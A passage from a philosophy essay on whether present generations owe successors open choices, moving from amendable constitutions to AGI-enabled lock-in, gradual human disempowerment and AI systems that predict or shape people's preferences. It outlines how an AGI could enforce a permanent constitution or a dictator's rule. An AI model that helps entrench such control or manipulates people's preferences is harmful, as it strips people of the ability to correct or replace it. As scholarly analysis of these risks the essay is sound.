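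Measures of overall freedom assess what individuals can do, so they barely register the loss. No citizen could have changed the constitution alone. In a country of 50 million voters, each would have had only a tiny chance of deciding the result, so measures that weight an option by the probability that a person can use it would give this freedom almost no value.

A constitution that citizens can amend may also leave them with less freedom. Suppose it gives each of them 100 options, and we expect the following if they can change it:

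| What later citizens do | Chance | Options for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the constitution | 90% | 100 |
| Replace it with a worse one | 5% | 40 |
| Replace it with a better one | 5% | 160 |

If later citizens can change the constitution, the average freedom is 100, the same as if nobody could change it. If we use square roots to give priority to people with less freedom, the permanent constitution does slightly better, at 10 against 9.95. If the chance of a better constitution rises to 6% and the chance of a worse one falls to 4%, leaving the choice open does better on both measures. The result depends on how well later citizens are likely to use their power, and the power itself adds nothing.

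Schmidt's reasons can conflict. His argument from uncertainty supports letting later generations change institutions as they learn more. But he also wants free institutions to last, and he judges institutions by how much freedom individuals will have. By that standard, they should be entrenched if that were the most reliable way to keep people free. He and Barrett suggest making institutions better at improving themselves, for example by encouraging experiments. This reconciles the two aims only if the experiments can extend to the constitution.

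Ferretti's argument also concerns individuals, and a permanent constitution might be the safest way to guarantee each of them a certain amount of freedom. Gosseries and Hoffmann's idea of sovereignty gives the clearest reason to object to such a constitution, because a generation that cannot change its constitution does not fully govern itself. But a sovereign generation could use its power to bind the next. Protecting the sovereignty of all generations would require a rule that forbids each of them from making its decisions permanent, and that rule would itself bind every later generation.

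It is less clear why individuals should care about a power they hold only collectively. A citizen who loses a vote on the constitution lives under one she did not choose, much as she would if no vote had been possible. She may still have reason to want the vote. If an equal say over the laws is part of being a free citizen, an amendable constitution has constitutive value for her, even if she would always vote to keep it unchanged. That value would not depend on how many constitutions she could choose from.

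People who are not yet born cannot have a say of this kind in decisions made now. In a lecture published by the Italian insurer Unipol (2010), Sen pointed out that the people whom environmental damage may harm most take no part in today's democratic decisions. A permanent constitution continues this exclusion after later citizens are born, because they can vote on other matters but never on what their predecessors settled in it. A country could instead require large majorities in two votes several years apart to amend it, which would protect individual freedoms against a sudden change of mood while still allowing change. But a steady majority of 55% might then live for decades under a constitution it wanted to replace.

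## Which view supports keeping paths open after advanced AI, 2022 to 2026

Even an unamendable constitution lasts only while enough people are willing to enforce it. Judges retire, officials change their minds and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. Since 2022, several writers have argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, could remove that limit.

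### How a decision could outlast the people who made it

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at some moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature can keep changing. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), gives the example of whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligent AI is developed. Either country's government might later change a great deal, but which country won could still affect how good the distant future is.

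MacAskill repeats the earlier paper's main mechanism, by which a government with no military rival could keep a constitution for ever. The government would train an AGI to understand the constitution and give it the goal of enforcing it. It would then put the AGI in charge of the police and the army, or build military robots that obey the constitution and stop anyone from making robots that don't. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no accident could destroy them all. Since AI systems may change as they learn, the government would also reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still had the same aim. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to say what the US Constitution means.

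A single country could do this within its own borders without a world government, and two countries could bind each other by treaty if each could verify what the other's machines would do.

Rulers could also change who lives under the constitution. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. He also expects that most beings created after AGI will be AI systems, whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would then not need to spy on his subjects, because they would sincerely support him. Even without a dictator, each generation could make sure the next shared its moral views.

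Past regimes often fell because of new inventions, foreign rivals or their own mistakes. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could weaken all of these causes, since rulers would have better forecasts and there might be little left to invent. He adds that a regime could become permanent gradually, through what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and then use those to secure another 40.

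This argument depends on the doubling. If each period of rule has a 95% chance of leading to the next and every period lasts 10 years, the chance that the regime survives for a thousand years is below 1%. If the first period lasts 10 years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, seven periods cover 1,270 years, and the chance of getting through all seven is about 70%. MacAskill gives reasons to expect that rulers will want to extend their power, but the claim that each success would let them plan twice as far ahead is a guess about technology that does not exist yet.

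*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how paths might close without anyone trying to close them. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without human work. A state that needs its citizens' taxes and military service has a reason to educate them and listen to them, but one that lives on taxes from AI companies has much less reason to. Firms that keep people in charge may lose business to firms that don't, and the winners can spend their profits on persuading voters and governments to allow more automation. People might end up rich but without influence, or unable to afford land and energy because AI systems can use both more profitably.

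### What anyone has observed so far

These are mostly arguments about what could happen. MacAskill's historical evidence is about rulers' motives. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Mary I burned Protestants, and Elizabeth I executed Catholics a few years later. Such cases make it likely that some rulers would use a tool for permanent control if they had one. They are not evidence that the tool would work, and in the English case Elizabeth replaced Mary's religious settlement with her own.

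Kulveit and colleagues note that US labour has received around 60% of national income for more than a century, and that consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70% of it. These figures support their claim that the economy depends on people, but they also mean that a century of mechanisation did not erode that dependence. Their argument that AI will erode it relies on the claim that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the thinking.

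The most direct reply to Kulveit and colleagues is *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), from the Czech Academy of Sciences. Jedlička objects that they consider only feedback that worsens people's losses and leave out resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects societies to take different courses, with the European Union perhaps better able than others to absorb job losses. The paper therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

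Resistance is clearly missing from many forecasts, but these precedents are weaker than they look. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. And strikes work because employers need the strikers, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about a time when employers won't. To make a difference, resistance probably has to come while people still have that leverage.

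Jedlička also gives a well-documented case of lock-in. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped make the same width standard in the United States, where it replaced more than twenty others. An early choice can therefore shape an industry for generations, but the American railways also show that people can change an entrenched standard if they are willing to pay for it. Nobody has yet observed a political arrangement that people were permanently unable to change, and MacAskill's probabilities for such an arrangement are his own judgement.

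### When nobody knows what successors will want

Suppose people today can make one form of society permanent or leave the decision to those who live a century from now. Do they have a duty to leave the decision open unless they have a strong enough reason not to?

If nobody knows what their successors will want, all four positions support a duty to keep paths open for them. On the outcome-only view, the reason is option value, as it was for the society that could keep both path A and path B open. The duty then depends on successors learning something before they choose. Schmidt adds a "temporal subsidiarity principle", under which people should leave a decision to those closest to it in time, since they will know which solutions suit their problems. On the view that options are useful whatever they are, present people have the same reason to keep paths open, without having to list what their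 successors might want. Those who think choosing is good in itself have a further reason, and those who base the duty on respect can say that present people should not set aims for strangers.

### When a system knows what they would choose

If an AI system predicted exactly what successors would choose and gave it to them, they would always live under the form of government they would have picked, without ever voting on it or comparing the alternatives.

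A system that halves the chance of getting a decision wrong also halves the gain from leaving it open, and a perfect system removes that gain. Someone who cares only about outcomes would then have no objection to closing off the alternatives, and would have a reason to do so if keeping them available had even a small drawback. So if advanced AI makes people more predictable, it weakens the outcome-based case for leaving them a choice.

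However, a permanent decision has to be right for as long as it lasts. If a system is right about each generation 99% of the time and its errors are independent, there is a 33% chance that it will be wrong at least once in a thousand years, or about forty generations. A system that makes a new prediction for each generation can correct itself, but then no particular form of government is permanent. Later generations still cannot change the system that decides for them, so people who care about outcomes need a way to replace it if it starts to fail.

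Predictions can also come true for bad reasons. A system could predict its successors' wishes perfectly by raising them to want whatever it planned to provide. *What is lock-in?* reports that Toby Ord uses the term "desired dystopia" for a world that people want even though it falls far short of what they could have achieved. A defender of the outcome-only view can object to such a world only if a good outcome requires more than people getting what they want. If knowledge or friendship also makes a life good, for example, he can object that the people in that world lack it. His verdict therefore depends on his theory of well-being as well as on the accuracy of the forecast.

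### Which of Carter's reasons survive?

Carter's argument from ignorance fails if the system's predictions are accurate. His argument from neutrality also fails in that case, as long as each person can have what she would have chosen. Neutrality matters again when people disagree about something they have to share, such as a constitution, because someone must decide how the system should combine their wishes.

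His argument from social progress still partly holds. People learn from trying things, so what they would choose today may differ from what they would choose after ten years of experiments. A system that predicts only their present choices would deprive them of what they would have discovered. A system that could also predict the discoveries could tell people about them, but it would need the results of experiments that nobody had carried out.

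His appeal to autonomy holds up best. A system can spare people the consequences of a mistake, but it cannot admit the mistake for them, stick to a principle on their behalf or take a risk in their place. The same is true of Scanlon's point about self-expression. If a system wrote to a woman's dying father in exactly the words she would have used, the letter would still not be from her. According to Schmidt, many arguments that freedom has intrinsic value treat it as part of something else that is good in itself, such as autonomy, so the appeal to autonomy belongs with the intrinsic view. But that appeal supports letting people make decisions about their own lives, and they could make many of these under a government that nobody can replace.

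Hurka's argument about rejecting alternatives also still holds, but it works best for alternatives that people have considered, and a population may never have considered most of the ways it could govern itself.

Reasons of respect apply even when we know what someone would choose. In Sen's example, doctors respect an unconscious patient by doing what she would have wanted. If she were awake, they would have to ask her, however sure they were of the answer. Successors will be able to answer for themselves, so a system that acts on predictions of their choices without asking treats them as if they could not decide.

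People might ask an AI system to decide for them. Respect would then require others to let them delegate, as long as they could take back the power to decide. On Pettit's account, their preferences would even be decisive, because they would have received something else if they had wanted it. He would object if they depended on a system they could not dismiss. So respect supports a duty to keep open one path in particular, a way for people to stop the system and decide for themselves.

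### A path nobody would take

Suppose people today close only one path, such as a world government that forbids music, and no successor would take that path in any circumstances.

It matters that nobody would take the path in *any* circumstances, because a path that nobody takes can still affect outcomes. Citizens may never use their power to dismiss a government, but officials may behave better because they know citizens would use it if provoked. The power would have no such effect if citizens wouldn't use it even then.

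The outcome-only view implies no duty to keep such a path open. Those who value options as means must agree if they are certain that the path is useless, but they could rarely be certain about the next thousand years. If having options is good as an end, successors lose something, though being unable to choose a world without music seems a trivial loss. Those who value choice as a matter of respect have reason to object only if the founders acted out of distrust, as the ministry did when it closed its courses.

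The answer changes if nobody would take the path because someone shaped people to reject it. Parents and teachers influence what children want, so shaping is not always wrong. The founders in MacAskill's example go further by choosing preferences that make later disagreement impossible. He compares moral progress to Max Planck's view that science advances as older generations die and newcomers with better ideas replace them. If he is right, people who care about outcomes should also object to such shaping, since the founders' successors may be unable to recognise mistakes that an ordinary generation would notice.

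### A path that is open only on paper

Kulveit and colleagues' scenario leads to a different kind of loss. Suppose successors keep the legal right to dismiss the AI systems that run their water supply, courts and food distribution, but nobody alive knows how to run these services without them. Citizens could still vote to dismiss the systems, but they would lose their water supply if they did.

Whether they are free to take this path depends on what freedom is. Schmidt thinks freedom requires ability, so he would say they are not free to take it. If only interference by other people limits freedom, they may be as free as ever, since competition between firms removed their power and nobody is stopping them now. On Kramer's theory, they may be neither free nor unfree to take the path, because they cannot take it but nobody is preventing them.

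People who hold the outcome-only view can reach a clear verdict without settling this. A right that people cannot use will not improve their lives, so people today should preserve the skills and bargaining power that later generations would need, as long as those generations would probably use them well. People who value options as means will say the same with fewer conditions. Those who think freedom of choice has intrinsic value can add that people who cannot replace their government are not choosing to keep it.

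Respect supports the duty to keep paths open less clearly when nobody set out to take people's power away. It gave no reason to clear the landslide from the road to the engineering college, and the decline of human labour might be just as unintended. Schmidt answers that a duty not to interfere can require extensive institutions, since laws and courts have to exist before they can protect anyone. This answer supports the duty when successors depend on a company or an official who could mistreat them, but gives it little support if they have merely forgotten how to run a waterworks.

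The table collects the verdicts on whether present people have a duty to keep the path open.

| Case | Outcome-only view | Non-specific instrumental value | Intrinsic value | Respect-based value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows what successors will want | Yes, because a later choice is likely to be better | Yes, because any path might prove useful | Yes, because choosing is also good in itself | Yes, because present people should not set their aims for them |
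| A system predicts what they would choose and provides it | No, while it stays accurate | No, unless people would learn things the system does not know | A reason remains, because they no longer decide | Yes, at least a way to stop the system |
| Nobody would ever take the path | No, because no outcome changes | No, if this is certain | A very weak reason, because there is one option fewer | Only if distrust was the motive, or someone shaped them to reject it |
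| The path is legal but out of reach | Yes, if they would use the power well | Yes, because an unusable option is no use as a means | Yes, if freedom requires ability | Yes, if their weakness leaves them at someone's mercy |

### Is intrinsic value weighty enough for a duty?

Even when a system predicts accurately, the intrinsic view still gives a reason to leave the choice to people, but a reason is weaker than a duty. For example, people today have some reason to save every old building, but they do nothing wrong by demolishing one to make room for a hospital.

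If Schmidt is right that most of freedom's value is instrumental, the intrinsic reason to keep paths open may be weak, especially for collective paths, where each person has so little say. The experiments on decision rights don't support a higher estimate. A larger future population doesn't make this reason stronger relative to the benefits of a permanent arrangement, because the total loss of choice and the total benefit grow at the same rate. If each person loses a choice worth 1 and gains benefits worth 10, the total benefit is ten times the total loss whether there are a thousand people or a trillion.

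Another difficulty is deciding which paths to keep, because every decision closes countless possibilities. A city that builds a park rules out the houses that might have stood there, but it would also rule out everyone's memories of the park if it left the land empty. Nobody could fulfil a duty to preserve every possibility, and if each one counts simply as an option, we can't decide which to keep by counting them. Weighting the paths by importance or variety brings back specific value, as it did with Hurka's rejected options.

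The intrinsic view is stronger if it protects people's power to choose and revise, whatever the paths turn out to be. This would include protecting education, laws that people can amend and the ability to form rival groups. An outcome-only view that allows for uncertainty would support much the same protections, so the two views differ only when people have nothing left to learn or correct.

Even then, open paths may do little for successors who lack the other things that autonomy requires. Schmidt observes that an outcome can contain a lot of freedom but very little autonomy. An example would be a population whose founders fixed its preferences, since it might have a thousand constitutions available but be incapable of wanting more than one.

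### Successors who would choose badly

Option value depends on what people do with their options. In *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, Oswald-Drummond (2023) uses this point to criticize one argument for preventing human extinction. According to that argument, people who are unsure whether the future will be good should keep humanity going, because later generations will know more and can still choose extinction. Oswald-Drummond replies that people in a terrible future would be very unlikely to have the control or the concern for others needed to stop it. If they had both, the future would probably not have become so terrible.

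Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, make a similar point about settling space. Successors wise enough to refrain for moral reasons would probably settle it decently if they went ahead. Selfish or malicious successors would make a worse decision than people could make today. Leaving the decision to them gains little in either case. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Oswald-Drummond quotes, adds that settlers who spread out before agreeing on their values may later be too far apart to coordinate, and so unable to use options that formally remain open.

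The objection also applies to other paths, because an option that people might misuse can have negative value. If misusing it would do ten times as much harm as using it well would do good, the option is worth keeping only if good use is more than ten times as likely as misuse. One reader commented on the essay that the argument is strongest for his own options, since he does not trust humanity to choose as he would.

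Our successors could also be somewhere between wise and malicious, as most societies so far have been. These societies have made serious mistakes and corrected some of them after long arguments. They benefit most from being able to change course because they can recognize errors they failed to avoid. How much option value remains depends on how likely such successors are, and we can learn little about that from the worst cases.

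Another of Oswald-Drummond's readers fairly complains that people may remember the title as a claim about option value in general. Keeping humanity alive does not by itself make its rulers wiser, but preserving rival parties, a free press and limits on power makes malicious rulers less likely to take over. These measures affect who the successors are as well as what they can choose. Lukas Gloor, whose criticism of the argument Oswald-Drummond also quotes, concedes that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so. One of his reasons is that later discoveries could change people's view of which risks matter most.

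The objection is strongest against the two of the four positions that value options as means. On the intrinsic view, a choice that people will misuse still has some value, but the harm can easily outweigh that value. Someone who appeals to respect cannot close a path merely because successors may be unwise, since that is the kind of distrust Bengtson calls paternalistic. They can, however, close it to stop some successors from enslaving others.

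### What waiting costs

Leaving a decision open also lets other people make it. MacAskill observes that it might seem "morally reckless" not to lock in good values when a fascist regime could take over later. A fascist could use the same reasoning to lock in fascist values against a later liberal democracy.

Suppose a society can adopt a permanent charter today worth 100. If it waits 20 years, it will know enough to write one worth 120, but each year there is some chance that a faction will seize power and impose a permanent regime worth nothing. The last column assumes that successors have an even chance of writing the better charter and otherwise adopt today's.

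| Yearly chance of a takeover | Value of waiting if they will improve the charter | Value of waiting if they have an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 114 | 105 |
| 0.5% | 109 | 99.5 |
| 1% | 98 | 90 |
| 2% | 80 | 73 |

Someone who cares only about outcomes should wait if the figure is above 100. Waiting is worthwhile if the yearly risk of a takeover is below about 0.9% when improvement is certain, or below about 0.5% when improvement has a 50% chance. Nobody can estimate that risk to half a percentage point, so reasonable people with the same values may disagree about whether to wait.

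If choice has intrinsic value, successors who write their own charter gain something from the choice itself. In the example's middle column, a gain of just over 2 is enough to make waiting worthwhile at a yearly risk of 1%. At 2%, the gain has to be about 30, or nearly a third of what the whole charter is worth. A modest intrinsic value can therefore change the decision in close cases, but it cannot justify a large risk of tyranny.

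Keeping paths open has drawbacks even if no tyrant appears. People who would have benefited from the charter go without it in the meantime. Some of the practices that a cautious society leaves open may also be wrong. Schmidt mentions factory farming. Leaving that question open does not help the animals, and the moral risk of allowing the practice may far outweigh the arguments for it.

Waiting can also start a race, because groups that expect their rivals to entrench themselves may rush to do it first, even if every group would rather have waited. Something similar happens in Jedlička's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. Preventing such a race requires an authority strong enough to hold every group back, and that authority might then entrench itself. MacAskill notes that surveillance could reduce the danger from new weapons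 but also help those in power stay there.

Measures against lock-in may fail, too. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill describes his proposals as potential actions, not deeply vetted. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures*, a response on an online forum, calls his arguments surprisingly robust but warns that many of the measures may have no effect. If a measure has a one-in-ten chance of keeping a path open, people today should be willing to give up only about a tenth as much for it as for one that is sure to work.

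A society can adopt a charter for thirty years rather than permanently, which brings most of the protection now and leaves the next decision to people who know more. MacAskill thinks that rival countries would probably both gain from some treaties enforced by AGI, and that these need not last indefinitely. The danger is that whoever benefits from the charter will use the thirty years to get it extended. In principle, the founders could give the enforcing AGI the goal of ending the charter on time, using the same methods that could have made it permanent. That would lock in the expiry date, and later generations would have to trust the AGI to stop enforcing the charter when it expired.
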